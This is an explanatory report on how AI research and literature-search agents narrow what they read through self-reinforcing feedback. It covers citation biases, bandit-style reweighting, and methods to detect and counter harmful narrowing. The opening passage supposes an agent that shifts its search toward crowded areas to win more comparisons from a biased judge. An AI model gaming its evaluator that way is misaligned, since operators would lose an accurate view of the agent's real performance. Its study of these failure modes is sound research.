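If agents really do better work in crowded areas, an agent that reweights its search toward those areas improves its papers, although the field may gain less from another paper on a popular subject. If the judge is biased, the same shift only wins the agent more comparisons. More exploration wouldn't correct either tendency, because crowded areas would still produce more recorded successes.

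The drift could be slow, however. Suppose a success means beating an average paper, and two areas one standard deviation apart succeed 50% and 56% of the time. In relative terms, that gap is only slightly larger than the one between 10% and 11% in the urn example, where the weaker area still had 22% of the balls after 12 million searches. A rule that compares success rates directly would concentrate on the crowded area much sooner.

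### What models cite from memory

Citations show more directly which parts of the literature a model uses. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from 2025 language-processing conferences and removed the sentences that contained citations, about 64,000 in all. The researchers gave six models the paper's title, the section heading, and the sentences before and after each gap, and had them write a replacement sentence with the same number of references. This let them compare each model's citations with the human ones in the same place.

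When citing work to support a claim, the models generally chose papers that were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those people chose. The gap was much smaller for citations that disagreed or contrasted with earlier work, where two models chose less-cited papers than people did. These citations made up 11–17% of the models' total, compared with 19% for the human authors.

These figures cover only the references that Liu and colleagues could find in a database, which made up between 40% and 82% of each model's references. Most of the rest were garbled or invented, judging by a sample from two of the models. A model probably reproduces references to famous papers most accurately, so excluding the faulty references may raise the average. The selection is still realistic, because an agent that checks its references would exclude the faulty ones too.

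Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7–10% of cases, but the models did so in at most 1.6%, so in this respect the models ranged more widely. An agent could therefore direct a researcher to papers from outside their own circle while still favouring the best-known ones.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and verified about 40,500 of them. The median reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, whereas the median paper in these fields has 50 to 100. But the prompts asked for work that was "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational". A person given the same request would also list highly cited papers, so the comparison with the median paper exaggerates the bias. The study by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing models and people on the same gap in the same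 text.

Naser's results on errors may matter more for a literature agent. Naser could not confidently match 27% of the references on language processing and AI to a real paper, compared with 50% of those in structural engineering. Across all fields, more than half of the unconfirmed references were probably real papers with some details wrong, and only 6% resembled no known paper. A model's memory therefore seems more accurate in some fields than in others. An agent that writes its first queries from memory could write better ones in the fields it knows, find more there, and take this as evidence that those fields are more productive.

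### When people choose the papers

A study of human researchers seems to suggest the opposite. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 246 million views and downloads on the preprint server arXiv. They compared visitors from Bing, which added an AI chat feature in February 2023, with visitors from Google. Their difference-in-differences method takes the change among Bing visitors and removes the change among Google visitors over the same period. For example, if Bing visitors opened 30% more books and Google visitors 3% more, the estimated effect would be about 26%.

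Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar result for books. Bing visitors also moved towards papers that were less cited and slightly newer, by about 0.2 years at the median. The researchers then followed authors whose abstracts began to show signs of AI writing. Compared with non-users, these authors cited work that was 0.38 years newer and had about 2% fewer citations.

| Study | Who chose the papers | Comparison | Result |
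|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A model, from memory | Human choices in the same sentence | Mostly 1.3–4.5 times as highly cited |
| Naser | A model, from memory, asked for important work | The median paper in the field | Medians of 359–1,132 citations against 50–100 |
| Kusumegi and colleagues, reading | People arriving from Bing | People arriving from Google | Newer and less-cited papers |
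| Kusumegi and colleagues, citing | Authors with signs of AI writing | Authors without such signs | Younger papers, about 2% fewer citations |

The findings are compatible because recalling papers, as a model does, differs from choosing them from search results, as a person does. A search engine can return papers that no model can recall, and the person can ignore a famous paper that doesn't fit. The size of the effects suggests that few authors copied their references from a model. If one reference in ten had been replaced by a paper 3.6 times as highly cited, roughly GPT-5.1's figure in the study by Liu and colleagues, the typical citation count would have risen by about 14%, but it fell slightly.

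Kusumegi and colleagues caution that they haven't shown cause and effect. People who adopt AI tools may differ from those who don't, and an author who uses a model to polish an abstract may never use one to find papers. Their data also end in June 2024, before research agents were common.

A literature agent falls between these cases. It has a search engine, but a model writes the queries and decides which results to keep. Liu and colleagues only partly answered whether search removes a model's preference for famous papers. When they gave GPT-5.1 live web search, it still wrote few critical citations, but they didn't report how highly cited its new references were. The agent that designed image classifiers for ten weeks kept returning to well-known papers even though it could search, which suggests that search access alone may not remove the preference.

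### Scientists who use AI

The broadest evidence on what happens to a whole field when its members adopt the same tools comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The study covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified about 311,000 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI.

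The researchers measured the range of topics by turning each paper into an embedding, sampling papers with and without AI, and recording the distance from each sample's centre to its furthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. This measure depends on one extreme paper, so it can miss crowding elsewhere, but the AI papers also had lower entropy, and the gap in range appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

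The 4.63% figure is the difference in range between papers that use AI and papers that don't. It doesn't measure how the range of science changed after AI came into use. Papers that share any technique are likely to have something in common, so papers that use electron microscopes might also cover a narrower range than the rest. Comparing AI with other widely used techniques would show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

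Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another, and found that this was 22% less common when the earlier work used AI. They take this to mean that many people are working separately on the same popular problems instead of building a new field together.

The study found that the use of AI in a topic was almost unrelated to how popular, highly cited or well funded the topic already was. This suggests that the feedback loop did not begin with success drawing AI users in. The amount of available data did matter, which suggests that researchers applied AI where it was easiest to apply. A research agent could narrow its search for the same reason, by favouring ideas that it can easily run and score.

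Individual scientists still have an incentive to use AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. These differences may partly reflect which scientists chose to use AI. Most of the papers also involve human researchers using older forms of machine learning, so the study provides little evidence about autonomous agents.

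*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI are more highly cited and, on average, more novel in how they combine earlier work and in what they study. This can be true while the range of topics shrinks. If ten groups each apply the same kind of neural network to a different alloy, every paper contains a new combination, but the ten papers are still similar to one another.

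### Agents that steer their own reading

Several recent studies come close to testing whether the papers an agent finds early narrow what it reads later. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark published in October, measures how well agents find the papers that inspired a piece of research. An agent's first search, which used the question exactly as written, found about a third of the target papers. All the follow-up searches together added only about a sixth, and about half of the targets never appeared in any search.

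In one of three cases the researchers traced in detail, the follow-up searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed the target papers. A harmful feedback loop would produce this behaviour, and here it occurred in an actual literature search. But later searches usually add less anyway, because the first has already found the easiest papers. The traces also don't show whether the agent chose the subtopic because its earlier results there had looked good.

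*Agon* (2026) describes a system designed to choose what to read based on what it has already found. It begins with searches from six angles, including methods, data and known failures. It then reads the most relevant papers, follows their references and the papers that cite them, and uses the new keywords in its next round. In its first run, the system found 55 candidates in the first round, 26 in the second and one in the third, then stopped. It had found closely related work that people had overlooked.

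A falling count like this could mean that the system had covered the subject, or that it had run out of papers it could reach through its own keywords and citations while another community worked on the same problem using different terms. A new search that didn't build on the system's earlier results could show which was true, but the account doesn't include one.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls the second possibility a "citation loop", in which an agent keeps retrieving the same group of papers that cite one another and prefers evidence for its current hypothesis. The paper presents this as a likely way for research agents to fail but doesn't measure how often it happens.

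*The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, November 2026) describes BRED, the nearest thing to an experiment. After each round of machine-learning experiments, a language model reads the best design so far and a log of earlier results, then decides whether to start a new line of work, add something to the best design, fine-tune it or stop. If it decides to start a new line or add something, the system turns that decision into six literature searches, so its past results directly influence what it reads.

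In one run, for example, the system had to forecast a series of measurements. It spent three rounds on three well-known approaches, none of which beat the starting program. It changed direction in the fourth round and had its first success. In the next three rounds, it used all of its reading to extend that design, which improved each time.

Wang and colleagues also varied how much of the history the model was given. The forecasting error was 0.430 with no history, 0.424 with only the last round, and 0.417 with the full history. Accuracy on an image task improved in the same order. Using the history therefore seems to help, but some of the benefit may have come from building on earlier code, because without the history every round also had to start again from the original program. For this comparison, they report only the best score, not the range of papers the system read or whether repeated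 runs settled on different approaches.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have directly compared an agent's searches with and without reweighting by past success. Such a study would run the same agent on the same literature many times under each condition and record how widely it searched and what it missed.

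## How to detect harmful narrowing

A fall in the effective number of areas doesn't prove a fault. In the ten-area example, even a near-optimal rule ends up at 2.2 effective areas after 10,000 searches. To tell whether narrowing did harm, an operator needs information the agent's log doesn't contain, such as results from other runs, or from searches the agent wouldn't have chosen.

| Check | Sign of harmful narrowing | Use so far |
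|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run from different starts | Runs settle in different areas, and some find much less than others | Used on research agents |
| Compare with an agent that doesn't reweight | The other agent succeeds often in areas this one has dropped | Partly used on research agents |
| Send random probes to neglected areas | Probes succeed more often than searches in the favoured area | Used in software for screening papers, a proposal for agents |
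| Compare the agent's gains with a held-out measure | A shrinking part of the agent's gains shows up on the held-out measure | Used on agents that edit code, a proposal for literature search |
| Log the propensity of every search | Corrected success rates rank the areas differently from the agent's weights | A proposal from statistical theory |

### Repeating the run

An operator can run several copies of the agent with the same model, papers and budget, giving each an empty memory and a different random seed. If the copies settle in different areas and some find much less than others, early luck probably decided where they ended up.

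*Fork-and-Flush* used this check on research agents. On one programming task, eight runs had best scores ranging from 68.3 to 100. On another, the two best runs shared one group of ideas and all the others had settled on a different one, so lower scores were associated with a particular direction. On a scheduling task, the groups overlapped and runs moved freely between them, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the groups.

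Running a known algorithm on the same problem can help reveal harmful narrowing. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to give nearly all the questions to one helper, often the worse one. A UCB rule mostly favoured the better helper. Fifty questions are too few to identify the better helper reliably, because telling 60% from 50% usually takes nearly 400 questions to each. Preferring the worse helper is therefore not evidence of a fault unless the model gives it almost every question.

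Operators need more runs to catch rarer faults. Ten runs give a 97% chance of catching a fault that affects 30% of runs, but it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of catching one that affects 5%.

Runs that agree are harder to interpret. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had a Llama model with a search tool answer each question ten times. On 21 of the 94 questions they analysed, most runs gave the same answer but at least 80% were wrong. A habit learned in training could likewise lead every copy of a research agent to the same poor area. Copies can also agree because a task is too easy or too hard. On logic puzzles, *Fork-and-Flush* found the largest differences between runs when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver, and almost none when the puzzle was very easy or far too hard for the model.

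Disagreement is harmless if the areas are equally good. The strength of the feedback can be measured separately by giving the agent two equally good options. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) did this with two options that each gave a reward 25% of the time. For a literature agent, an operator could randomly split one area's papers into two artificial areas with neutral names. A strong and lasting preference for one half could not reflect its quality. Nobody appears to have tried this.

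### Comparing with an agent that does not reweight

If the agent uses a table of weights to divide up its searches, an operator can run a copy with the table frozen at its starting values. If a language model chooses which areas to search, the operator can instead hide the record of past successes from it. Any narrowness that remains comes from the model's habits.

The closest test on a research agent is the random-edit loop of He and colleagues, but the loop also stopped the model from responding to the current code. Tang and Yang's single-prompt ideas serve a similar purpose, but only for the start of a search.

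The total number of useful papers is a poor basis for comparing the agent with its frozen copy. In the ten-area example, about 180 searches by each would usually be enough to show that the agent had settled in the good area. If it had settled in an ordinary area, showing this would take about 8,100 searches by each, because the agent's 5% success rate is so close to the frozen copy's 6%.

The frozen copy's record for each area is much more informative. After 1,000 searches, it has made about 100 in each area, and the good area has the most successes in 94% of cases. An operator can then check whether the ordinary agent has dropped that area. The disadvantage is having to run 1,000 searches with a low success rate, although the papers they find are still useful.

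### Probing neglected areas

A check that takes less work is to probe only the areas the agent has dropped. A probe is an ordinary search whose query doesn't depend on the agent's record. For example, a program could use the titles of randomly chosen papers from the area as queries.

If an area's success rate is 10%, the chance that n probes all fail is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. So 29 straight failures are enough to reject a success rate of 10% or more at the 5% level. The table gives the number of probes needed for other rates and when one or two probes succeed. The operator should fix the number of probes in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look convincing makes errors more likely.

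| Success rate to reject | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A single success in an area doesn't show that the agent was wrong to leave it. An ordinary area with a 5% success rate produces at least one success in 29 probes 77% of the time. If the operator follows up only on areas with four or more successes in 29 probes, they will follow up on the good area 65% of the time and on each ordinary area about 5% of the time.

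Probing nine areas 29 times each takes 261 searches, which is under 3% of a run of 10,000 but about a quarter of a run of 1,000. Testing more areas also raises the chance of wrongly dismissing at least one. If all nine had a success rate of 10%, that chance would be about 35%. To keep it below 5%, the operator would need to see 50 straight failures in an area before dismissing it.

Software for systematic reviews, which aim to find every study on a question, already faces this problem. It ranks papers by predicted relevance, a person labels those at the top, and the software learns from the labels. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposes interrupting this process to draw a random sample of the unread papers. It then uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, to test whether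 the search has found a chosen share of the relevant papers.

Suppose an agent has found 60 useful papers and 2,000 papers remain unread. If it has found less than 80% of all the useful papers, at least 16 must remain. Drawing about 340 unread papers at random without finding a useful one would rule this out at the 5% level. If it has found less than 95%, at least four remain, and ruling this out takes 1,054 draws, more than half of the unread papers. With 20,000 unread papers, both figures would be about ten times as large. A run of irrelevant papers therefore means little unless one knows how many papers are left. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen found that stopping after 50, 100 or 200 irrelevant papers in a row gave inconsistent results across datasets. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* recommends that anyone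 who stops early state how confident they are of having found a given share of the useful papers.

A judge that overlooks unfamiliar work would make a good area fail this test, so a person or a different model should assess at least some of the papers.

### Using a measure the agent cannot see

Comparing an agent's gains on its own test with its gains on a hidden test requires calibration, which He and colleagues did using edits of known quality. Without calibration, a small gain on the hidden test relative to the agent's own might only mean that the tests measure different abilities.

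They also argue that a simple mismatch between tests would produce a constant gap, whereas the gap on their instruction task more than tripled between rounds 60 and 300. But a mismatch can also produce a growing gap. If half of every gain carries over from one test to the other, the gap is 2 points after a 4-point gain and 5 points after a 10-point gain, even though nothing has got worse. The share that carries over is more informative, and it was lower in the single 1,000-round run than in the 300-round runs on the same task.

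A literature agent has no benchmark score, but there are at least two possible substitutes. A specialist could reassess a random sample of the papers that the agent accepted. This would reveal whether the agent's judging is too lenient, but an agent could pass without ever searching the best area. Alternatively, an operator could take a review article published after the model's training, hide its reference list, and count how many of the listed papers the agent finds in each area. This would reveal gaps in coverage, but only in areas that the review covers.

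Either measure becomes less reliable if the operator keeps using it to choose between versions of the agent, so it helps to save one test for the end, as He and colleagues did.

### Logging the odds of every search

An agent's log usually records where it searched, but not how likely it was to search there. Safdar and Saadeldin required their agent to record the motivation, change, budget and result of every experiment, including failures. Many logs contain less than this, but even this record doesn't show how likely the agent was to choose each alternative.

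An operator who knows the propensity of each search, meaning the probability that the agent would run it, can correct for the agent's habit of searching an area mainly when it expects to succeed. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 questions, half of them about methods. It searches area 7 for 50% of the methods questions and 5% of the others. The 250 searches on methods questions yield 50 successes, and the 25 searches on other questions yield one. The raw success rate is 51/275, or 18.5%.

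The correction divides each success by its propensity, adds up the results and divides by the number of questions:

(50/0.5 + 1/0.05) / 1,000 = 12%.

The correction estimates how often area 7 would have succeeded if the agent had searched it for every question. If another area succeeds for 15% of all questions, comparing raw rates wrongly ranks area 7 above it. When the probability that the agent searches an area never changes, the correction makes no difference on average.

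The correction is unreliable when propensities are very small. One success with a propensity of 0.1% counts as 1,000 successes, and nothing can correct for an area whose propensity was zero. The greedy rule gives every area but one a propensity of zero, unless there is a tie.

If a language model picks the area, its propensities are unknown. An operator could estimate them by giving the model the same prompt 100 times, but an area with a 1% chance would never come up in 37% of such tests. A more accurate method would be to have the model state a probability for each area and let a program make the draw, although this may change how the model behaves, as it did with GPT-4 in the button tests. None of the experiments on research agents appears to have used logged propensities in this way.

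### Areas, embeddings and time windows

Several of these checks depend on how the operator divides the literature into areas. Suppose an agent begins by searching ten areas equally, and those areas form two groups of five. If the agent later splits its searches evenly between one area in each group, the effective number of areas falls from ten to two, but the effective number of groups is still two.

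He and colleagues tested how much this mattered in their data by sorting the same edits in several ways. The table shows how much the effective number of categories fell between rounds 30 and 300 on the instruction task, calculated from their entropy figures.

| How they sorted the edits | Ordinary loop | DAPS |
|---|---|---|
| 4 broad categories | 34% | 6% |
| 9 original categories | 44% | 8% |
| 17 fine categories | 55% | 10% |
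| Fine categories regrouped at random into 9 | 40% | 9% |
| 9 original categories, labelled by people | 40% | 7% |

The size of the fall depends on the categories, but the ordinary loop narrowed much more than DAPS in every row. The fall in active ideas also stayed between 62% and 71% with a different embedding, clustering method or model for summarising the edits. Such agreement isn't guaranteed. Winecoff and colleagues found that changing one line reversed their result.

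Distances between programs can vary more with the mapping method than categories do. *Fork-and-Flush* used two methods to map the same judgements of similarity between programs. One run's jump to a new group of ideas was 43 times the typical step on one map and 10 times on the other. The jump was unusually large on both maps, but neither ratio means much by itself.

Averages can hide repetition too. If four papers form two pairs of duplicates, and papers from different pairs are 0.9 apart, the average distance between papers is 0.6, the same as if all four were 0.6 apart. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) therefore also reports the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, which would be 0 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. A measure may also suit some kinds of text better than others. *PLDiv* (2026) introduces one that matched human ratings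 of diversity well for dialogue responses and short completions, but less well for stories.

The effective number also depends on the time window. If an agent searches ten areas equally for 500 searches and then only one for the next 500, its shares over the whole run give an effective number of 5.3, even though it now searches only one area. A shorter window reveals the change sooner but makes the agent's searching look narrower than it is. Twenty searches spread at random over ten equally likely areas give an effective number of about 7.7, and 200 give about 9.8. A window that counts successes instead of searches goes back further. At a 3% success rate, the last 20 successes span almost 700 searches.

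### Different words for the same idea

Measures based on wording can miss narrowing altogether, as they did with the code edits that He and colleagues studied. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in long conversations among three language models, whose vocabulary kept growing while the range of meanings stayed limited. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), whether measures of varied wording agreed with measures of varied ideas depended on the dataset.

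The same idea can be phrased as many different queries. For example, "sulphur poisoning of catalysts" and "catalyst deviation by sulphur compounds" may return the same papers. The low overlap that Zhou and colleagues measured between different runs' queries could partly reflect such rephrasing. Comparing the papers that two searches return, instead of their queries, avoids this problem. In Mehta and Datta's experiment, the similarity of the text that runs had retrieved was a much better predictor of how consistently they behaved than the overlap between their queries.

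When there are no retrieved papers to compare, an operator can reduce differences in wording by putting the agent's outputs into a standard form before comparing them. *Fork-and-Flush* had a language model rewrite each program as a standard description of what it did, then judge which descriptions were most alike. Maps built from these judgements correctly predicted 85% of the judgements that the researchers had set aside, compared with 56% for guesses based only on which run each program came from. But the same model wrote and judged the descriptions, so any difference it failed to notice would be missing from both the descriptions and the judgements.

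### An experiment that would isolate the loop

These checks can show that a particular agent has narrowed harmfully, but they can't always show that its own successes caused the narrowing. Testing that would require switching the reweighting on and off while keeping everything else the same.

Byrne, Hofstee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Active learning model and prior knowledge on discovery time*, came close to part of such an experiment. They used 5,920 papers on software faults, 48 of which people had already marked as relevant for a published review. A screening program started with one relevant paper and ten irrelevant ones. It then repeatedly picked the unread paper it rated most likely to be relevant, received the correct label and learned from it. The researchers ran this greedy search 48 times, starting once from each relevant paper.

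The starting paper made no significant difference to how quickly the program found the others. Across different starting papers, the hardest paper to find came up after an average of 1,318 papers, with a standard deviation of 20. When the researchers varied the learning algorithm and the text representation, the average was 1,682 and the standard deviation 1,076. The text representation can therefore affect what a search finds as well as how broad it looks.

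This is evidence against lock-in from early successes, but the conditions were favourable. The program learned from failures as well as successes, always received correct labels, and continued until it had found everything. A research agent with a limited budget and an unreliable judge may have none of these advantages. The study also covered only one topic and always had the program learn from its results.

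An experiment on a research agent could work as follows:

1. Take a fixed collection of papers that people have already labelled as relevant or not, and divide it into areas before the first run. Prepare one version in which a single area has a higher success rate, and another in which all areas are equal.
2. Have a program draw the area for each search from a table of weights and record the propensities. The language model writes the queries without seeing past results, and the existing labels determine success.
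3. Compare three conditions: weights that never change, weights that gain one point per success, and weights that gain one point divided by the propensity of the search.
4. Give one randomly chosen area a head start of five points in each run.
5. Repeat every condition with several models and many random seeds.
6. In later runs, let the model see its history, or replace the labels with a language model's verdicts, changing one thing at a time.

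The head start lets the experimenter control luck. If an area's final share is higher in runs where it had the head start, the early advantage must have caused the difference. In the ten-area example, five extra points keep an ordinary area ahead of the good one for about 500 searches on average, so runs should last at least 2,000 searches. The good area would then need at least 180 relevant papers, far more than there were in the collection that Byrne and colleagues used. Detecting a rise in lock-in from 10% to 30% of runs takes about 60 runs per condition, or 720 in total for three conditions and four models.

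| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| With one point per success, the head start still affects the final shares, and runs miss relevant papers that the fixed-weight runs find. Dividing by propensity removes most of the effect. | Strong evidence of harmful self-reinforcement |
| The head start affects the final shares, but runs find as many relevant papers whichever area had it. | Self-reinforcement without much harm |
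| Runs reach the best area wherever the head start was. | Evidence against lock-in: the search converges sensibly |
| Runs with fixed weights miss the same papers. | The model's queries are the cause, not the loop |
| The problem appears only when a language model judges the papers. | The judge is the cause, alone or together with the loop |

Comparing the two kinds of update by the total number of papers found would be misleading, because dividing by propensity holds the good area to 25% of searches in the ten-area example. Corrected runs could find fewer useful papers than uncorrected ones even if the correction completely removed the effect of early luck.

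## Ways to keep the search broad, and what they cost

How to broaden a search depends on whether feedback, the language model's habits or a biased judge narrowed it. Every remedy also leaves fewer searches for the best area.

### Reserving searches for every area

An exploration floor guarantees every area a minimum share of the searches, regardless of its past results. Suppose an agent in the ten-area example spreads 30% of its searches evenly over all ten areas and puts the rest into its favourite. The favourite gets 73% and each other area 3%, so the effective number of areas is about 3.2. If the favourite is the good area, 1,000 searches find about 123 useful papers, compared with 150 if all 1,000 went there. An agent that puts all 1,000 into an ordinary area finds 50.

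| Searches spread evenly | Favourite's share | Effective number of areas | Useful papers per 1,000 searches if the favourite is good | If the favourite is ordinary | Average searches until a neglected good area has its first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 150 | 50 | Never |
| 10% | 91% | 1.6 | 141 | 51 | 667 |
| 30% | 73% | 3.2 | 123 | 53 | 222 |
| 50% | 55% | 5.3 | 105 | 55 | 133 |

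The floor barely helps unless the agent uses the results to move the other 70% of its searches to a better area. To find that area, the agent has to compare success rates rather than numbers of successes. In 1,000 searches, the ordinary favourite has about 36 successes and the neglected good area has four or five, so the good area's total never catches up.

A 30% floor loses 27 useful papers per 1,000 searches in a run that would have found the good area anyway, and gains up to 73 in a run that would have stayed in an ordinary area. It can therefore raise the average only if more than about 27% of runs would otherwise stay in an ordinary area. With the greedy rule, about 72% of runs do. A UCB rule returns to neglected areas by itself, so adding a floor to it is mostly a waste. Floors also become less useful as the number of areas grows. With 100 areas, a 30% floor gives each neglected area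 three searches in 1,000, which is too few to learn anything.

Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, studied floors as a way to stop news feeds from showing a reader only one kind of story. In one simulation, an algorithm chose among two groups of four items, and items in the less popular group produced a reward 10 percentage points less often. Guaranteeing each group a quarter of the choices lowered the average reward by only about 2.5 points. The loss was this small because the algorithm still picked the best items within the less popular group. A method that filled the quota with random items did much worse. A research agent should therefore use its reserved searches for the best queries it can write in each area. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (2023) also reports that users lose only a little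 when a platform has to diversify what it shows them.

Celis and colleagues also tried capping each group's share, using ratings from 21 news readers. Loose caps reduced performance less than floors that guaranteed the same degree of balance, because a cap lets the algorithm avoid the worst groups. In the ten-area example, suppose one of the ordinary areas has a success rate of 12%. An agent that caps its favourite area at 73% of searches and uses the rest on that 12% area finds about 142 useful papers per 1,000 searches, compared with 125 under the 30% floor. But it never searches the other eight areas, so a cap doesn't return the agent to a good area it has already dropped.

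An agent can use fewer random searches by exploring heavily at first and then less and less. Celis and colleagues tested one algorithm that made a random choice at step t with probability 10/t, on top of any guaranteed shares. This adds up to about 56 random choices in the first 1,000 steps. That was enough in their first simulation, where every item gave a reward at least 18% of the time. In the ten-area example, the good area would get only five or six of these random searches, and there is about a 40% chance that all of them would fail.

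### Weighting successes by propensity

An agent can also correct for how often it searches each area by dividing each success by the probability of searching that area, called its propensity. In 1,000 searches, the agent with a 30% floor that has settled on an ordinary area averages 36.5 successes there and 4.5 in the good area. Dividing by the propensities gives 36.5/0.73 = 50 and 4.5/0.03 = 150, the average number of successes each area would have produced if it had received all 1,000 searches.

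The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average. If the agent searches an area with probability p and a search there succeeds with probability r, the area gains 1/p with probability p × r. Its average gain per search is

p × r × (1/p) = r,

so how often the agent searches the area no longer matters, as long as p is above zero. Unlike the second-draw correction for the urn, this works for any number of areas.

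However, the estimates for neglected areas are noisy. One success in an area with a 3% share counts 33 times, as much as 24 successes in the favourite. After 1,000 searches, the typical error is about 7 percentage points for the good area and less than 1 for the favourite. The good area looks better than the favourite in about 94% of runs, but so does each neglected ordinary area in about 44%. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), which uses the method to correct ratings data, also links the method's accuracy to how uneven the propensities are.

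A common way to reduce this noise is to cap the weights by treating every propensity below some minimum as equal to it. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) proves that capping always reduces the variance but introduces a bias. With a minimum of 10%, a success in a neglected area counts 10 times instead of 33. The typical error for the good area falls from 7 points to 2, but its estimated success rate falls from 15% to 4.5%, so it again looks worse than the ordinary favourite, which has 5%. An exploration floor limits the weights without this bias because it raises the real propensities.

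*Recommendations as Treatments* also describes a self-normalised version, which usually has less variance and only a small bias. It divides an area's weighted successes by the total weight of all its searches, including the failures. If the propensity never changes, the result is the area's success rate. Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a prediction of each outcome. According to *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026), this estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are right. In the ten-area example, even knowing the good area's success rate exactly would reduce the typical error only from 7.1 points to 6.5, because most of the noise comes from luck in individual searches.

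### Forgetting old results

If an area stops being productive during a run, its old successes can keep an agent searching there. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) analysed two versions of UCB that limit the influence of old results. Discounted UCB reduces the weight of every past result by a fixed percentage with each new choice. At 1% per search, a result counts for 37% of its original weight after 100 searches and 13% after 200. Sliding-window UCB uses only a fixed number of the most recent results.

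Garivier and Moulines tested both forgetting rules on three options over 10,000 rounds. The first option always succeeded 50% of the time and the second 30%. The third succeeded 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeded 90% of the time. Ordinary UCB quickly switched to the third option when it improved, but took a very long time to return to the first after the third got worse. This is because 2,000 rounds at 90% raise the third option's average so much that it takes another 8,000 rounds at 40% to bring it down to 50%, and only 5,000 rounds were left. Both forgetting rules adapted much faster, although Garivier and Moulines had tuned them to the length of the run and the number of changes.

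Forgetting doesn't by itself bring an agent back to an area it has dropped. *Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025) explains that discounted UCB also shrinks the records of options the agent isn't choosing. Successes and search counts shrink by the same factor, so the area's success rate stays the same. An area with no successes in three searches still has a success rate of zero 200 searches later, and a greedy agent still ignores it. A UCB agent returns because its uncertainty bonus grows as the area's search count shrinks, reaching about 2.7 times its old size when the count falls to 13% of its old value.

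In an agent that adds points for successes, forgetting can speed up the narrowing. Suppose the agent discounts all points by 1% per search. A favourite area that succeeds 5% of the time and gets nearly all the searches settles at about five points. A neglected area that starts with one point has 0.13 points left after 200 searches, unless one of its few searches succeeds. Its share of the two areas' combined points falls from 17% to under 3%.

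Garivier and Moulines also prove that no rule can both be highly efficient in a stable world and respond quickly to changes. They compare a rule's regret when nothing changes with its regret when a neglected option becomes the best for part of the run. Under mild conditions, the product of the two is at least a constant times T, the length of the run. A rule that rarely tries an option must have long periods when it hardly tries it, and the option may improve during one of them. Standard UCB's regret in a stable world grows with ln T, so its regret after such a change must grow at least as fast as T/ln T, which is almost in proportion to the length of the run.

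Forgetting also leaves an agent with too little evidence when successes are rare. An agent that discounts past results by 1% per search effectively remembers about 100 searches. In the ten-area example, 100 searches produce between 5 and 15 successes, far too few to compare ten areas.

### Changing what the model proposes

Spreading searches more evenly doesn't prevent a language model from proposing similar ideas everywhere. To counter this, He et al. filtered the model's proposals to favour rare kinds of edit. Several other designs from 2026 change what the model sees before it proposes an idea.

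*Fork-and-Flush* tests the simplest of these. Its method for getting agents out of their "idea basins" works as follows:

1. Start four agents with no files and no history, give each about 6% of the budget, and keep the one with the best score.
2. Let that agent continue alone until the run has used a third of the budget.
3. Give copies of its files to four agents with empty chat histories, let each spend another 6%, and keep the best.
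4. Let the winner continue alone, then repeat step 3 after two thirds of the budget.

The researchers compared this method with other ways of using the same budget on 13 tasks, such as packing shapes into a rectangle and locating the source of groundwater pollution. They rescaled the scores on each task so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1. *Fork-and-Flush* reports an average of 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four independent runs that each used a quarter of the budget. The method had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks.

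The rescaling makes small improvements look large. The average rose from 72.59 to 72.81 on one task and from 23.7 to 57.5 on another, but both tasks count equally. So the result is better evidence that the method usually helps than of how much it helps.

On 11 of the tasks, the researchers also tested clearing the history and splitting the run as separate changes. A single run averaged 0.45. Clearing alone raised this to 0.55, splitting alone to 0.57, and both together to 0.71. Clearing alone gives the agent no extra chances to find something new, so its average gain supports the idea that the history contributes to the narrowing. But clearing alone lowered the average on five of the 11 tasks.

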